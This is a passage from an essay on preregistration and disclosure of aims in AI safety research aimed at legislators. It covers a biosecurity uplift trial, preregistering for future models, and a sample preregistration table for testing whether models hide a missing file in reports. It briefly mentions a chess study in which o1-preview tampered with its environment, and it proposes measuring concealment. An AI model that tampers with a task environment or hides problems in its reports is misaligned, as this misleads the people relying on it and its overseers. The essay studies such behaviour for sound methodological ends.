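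Registration mattered here because the trial also produced a more alarming result. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it (*p* = 0.025). A group that wanted to frighten legislators could have presented this as the main finding if it hadn't already registered a different main outcome. Hong and colleagues report it as a secondary result. In an analysis they devised afterwards, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

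The null result is weaker evidence than it sounds, however. Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A company could truthfully tell a senator that the trial found no significant difference, and the senator might wrongly conclude that AI gives no help.

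The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, funded the study along with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Their interests probably differed, which may have offered some protection. AI companies would welcome a reassuring result, while a biosecurity funder has reason to take the danger seriously.

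The authors declare no competing interests. That may be correct by the usual standards, but one of the senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR. The paper states his affiliation and the funders' seats elsewhere. A disclosure of aims would put this information in one place and add what the authors and funders want governments to do.

### Registering a study of a model that will soon be replaced

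Preregistration seems to be uncommon in AI safety, though nobody appears to have counted how many studies use it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI research venues don't require it. The paper recommends requiring it, but acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful.

The pace of AI development makes it harder still. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the last weeks of their trial. By the time their paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can also change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends registering the exact version and keeping complete logs.

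Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that preregistration protects a study only if the data don't exist yet. If a model has already been released, a researcher can privately try prompts on it until one works, register that prompt and then run the study as if for the first time. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments need it more, because they make it so easy to search for a result. Researchers who use her template report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and although they can lie about this, complete logs make lying riskier.

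Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher works out the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020, before the release of public chatbots, as written by humans or by AI. A prompt counted as successful manipulation if it made a model label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Prompts that manipulated one model failed on the next in 73.9% of cases. In a similar test with food diaries, the figure was 72.7%. They then registered their own study in March 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, which was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven prompts that had manipulated its predecessor failed on it.

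The method works best when a model is the measuring instrument. The reviews from 2020 were written by people, so they stay the same whichever model reads them. But in AI safety, researchers are usually studying the model itself, and a new model may behave differently. If Palisade had registered its chess study for the model that followed o1-preview, it would have found no tampering, even though the earlier behaviour was real. Testing both models would show legislators whether the behaviour exists and whether it lasts.

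Researchers can't preregister some of the most important work, such as the investigation of an accident, but they can label it exploratory and preregister a follow-up experiment.

### A demonstration for legislators

Suppose Ruth's group supports the licensing bill and wants to show legislators how AI models hide problems. It will ask models to write office reports from a set of files, one of which is missing. An honest model would mention the missing file. Before the main test, the group registers this plan:

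| Line in the preregistration | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "We will measure how often a model submits a report without mentioning the missing file." | The group can't widen its definition of hiding after it sees the answers. |
| "We will test the newest general model from companies A, B and C on 1 March, and each company's next model when it comes out." | The group can't drop a model that behaves well, and the later tests show whether the behaviour lasts. |
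| "We have already tried 14 prompts on company A's current model. With five of them, it always mentioned the file." | Readers learn how much the group searched before choosing a prompt. |
| "The exact prompt, settings and grading rules are attached." | Others can repeat the test, and the group can't reword the prompt to get a better result. |
| "Each model will do 400 tasks. If it fails to produce a report, we will try once more and then count the failure separately." | The group can't stop when the numbers look good or discard inconvenient answers. At a rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. |
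| "Two people will grade every report without knowing which model wrote it. An opponent of the bill will choose one of them. We will report their disagreements." | The group's hopes can't decide the borderline cases. |
| "If a model hides the missing file in fewer than 4 of 400 tasks, we will tell legislators that this behaviour was rare in our test." | The group has to accept a reassuring result as reassuring. |
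| "We will publish every result and transcript for the first three models by 30 April, and for each later model within two months of its release." | The group can't bury a null result. |
| "At the briefing, we will show one report that hid the missing file, if there is one, and one that mentioned it, both chosen at random." | Legislators won't see only the most frightening example. |
| "Our press release will begin: 'The models hid a missing file in __, __ and __ of 400 tasks.'" | The group can't write a more dramatic opening once it knows the results. |

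The last two lines go beyond an ordinary preregistration. Random examples may be dull, which would be a real sacrifice for a group that depends on public attention. But a demonstration persuades people mainly through the example they see, so it makes little sense to register the statistics if whoever prepares the slides can still choose the example.

The plan still doesn't correct the choice of question. The group therefore gives legislators a disclosure of aims as well:

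| Line in the disclosure | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "We want parliament to pass the licensing bill, and two of our staff lobby for it." | It names the policy. "We care about safe AI" would tell legislators almost nothing. |
| "The foundation that paid for this study also pays for our lobbying." | Legislators can see that the research and the campaign share a funder. |
| "We chose this test because we expected the models to do badly." | It admits a bias that preregistration can't remove. |
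| "A good result would not have changed our minds about the bill." | It says how much the group's own opinion depends on the test. A group that would change its mind should say which result would do it. |
| "This test does not show that licensing would solve the problem. Auditors with activity logs might catch most cases." | It separates the finding from the recommendation, and makes the group mention a rival policy. |
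| "Dr Okafor, who opposes the bill, has all our data. Her comments are attached." | Legislators can get another opinion without having to find an expert themselves. |

The experiments on disclosure suggest that the committee's clerk could send it to legislators a few days before the briefing, so that they have time to think before they vote and don't first hear about the group's aims from Ruth herself. The clerk should send Dr Okafor's comments with it, because Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people to discount biased advice only under nearly perfect conditions, one of which was that both opinions arrived together. The second adviser in that experiment was also unbiased, unlike Dr Okafor, so the clerk might add a page from somebody who has taken no position on the bill.
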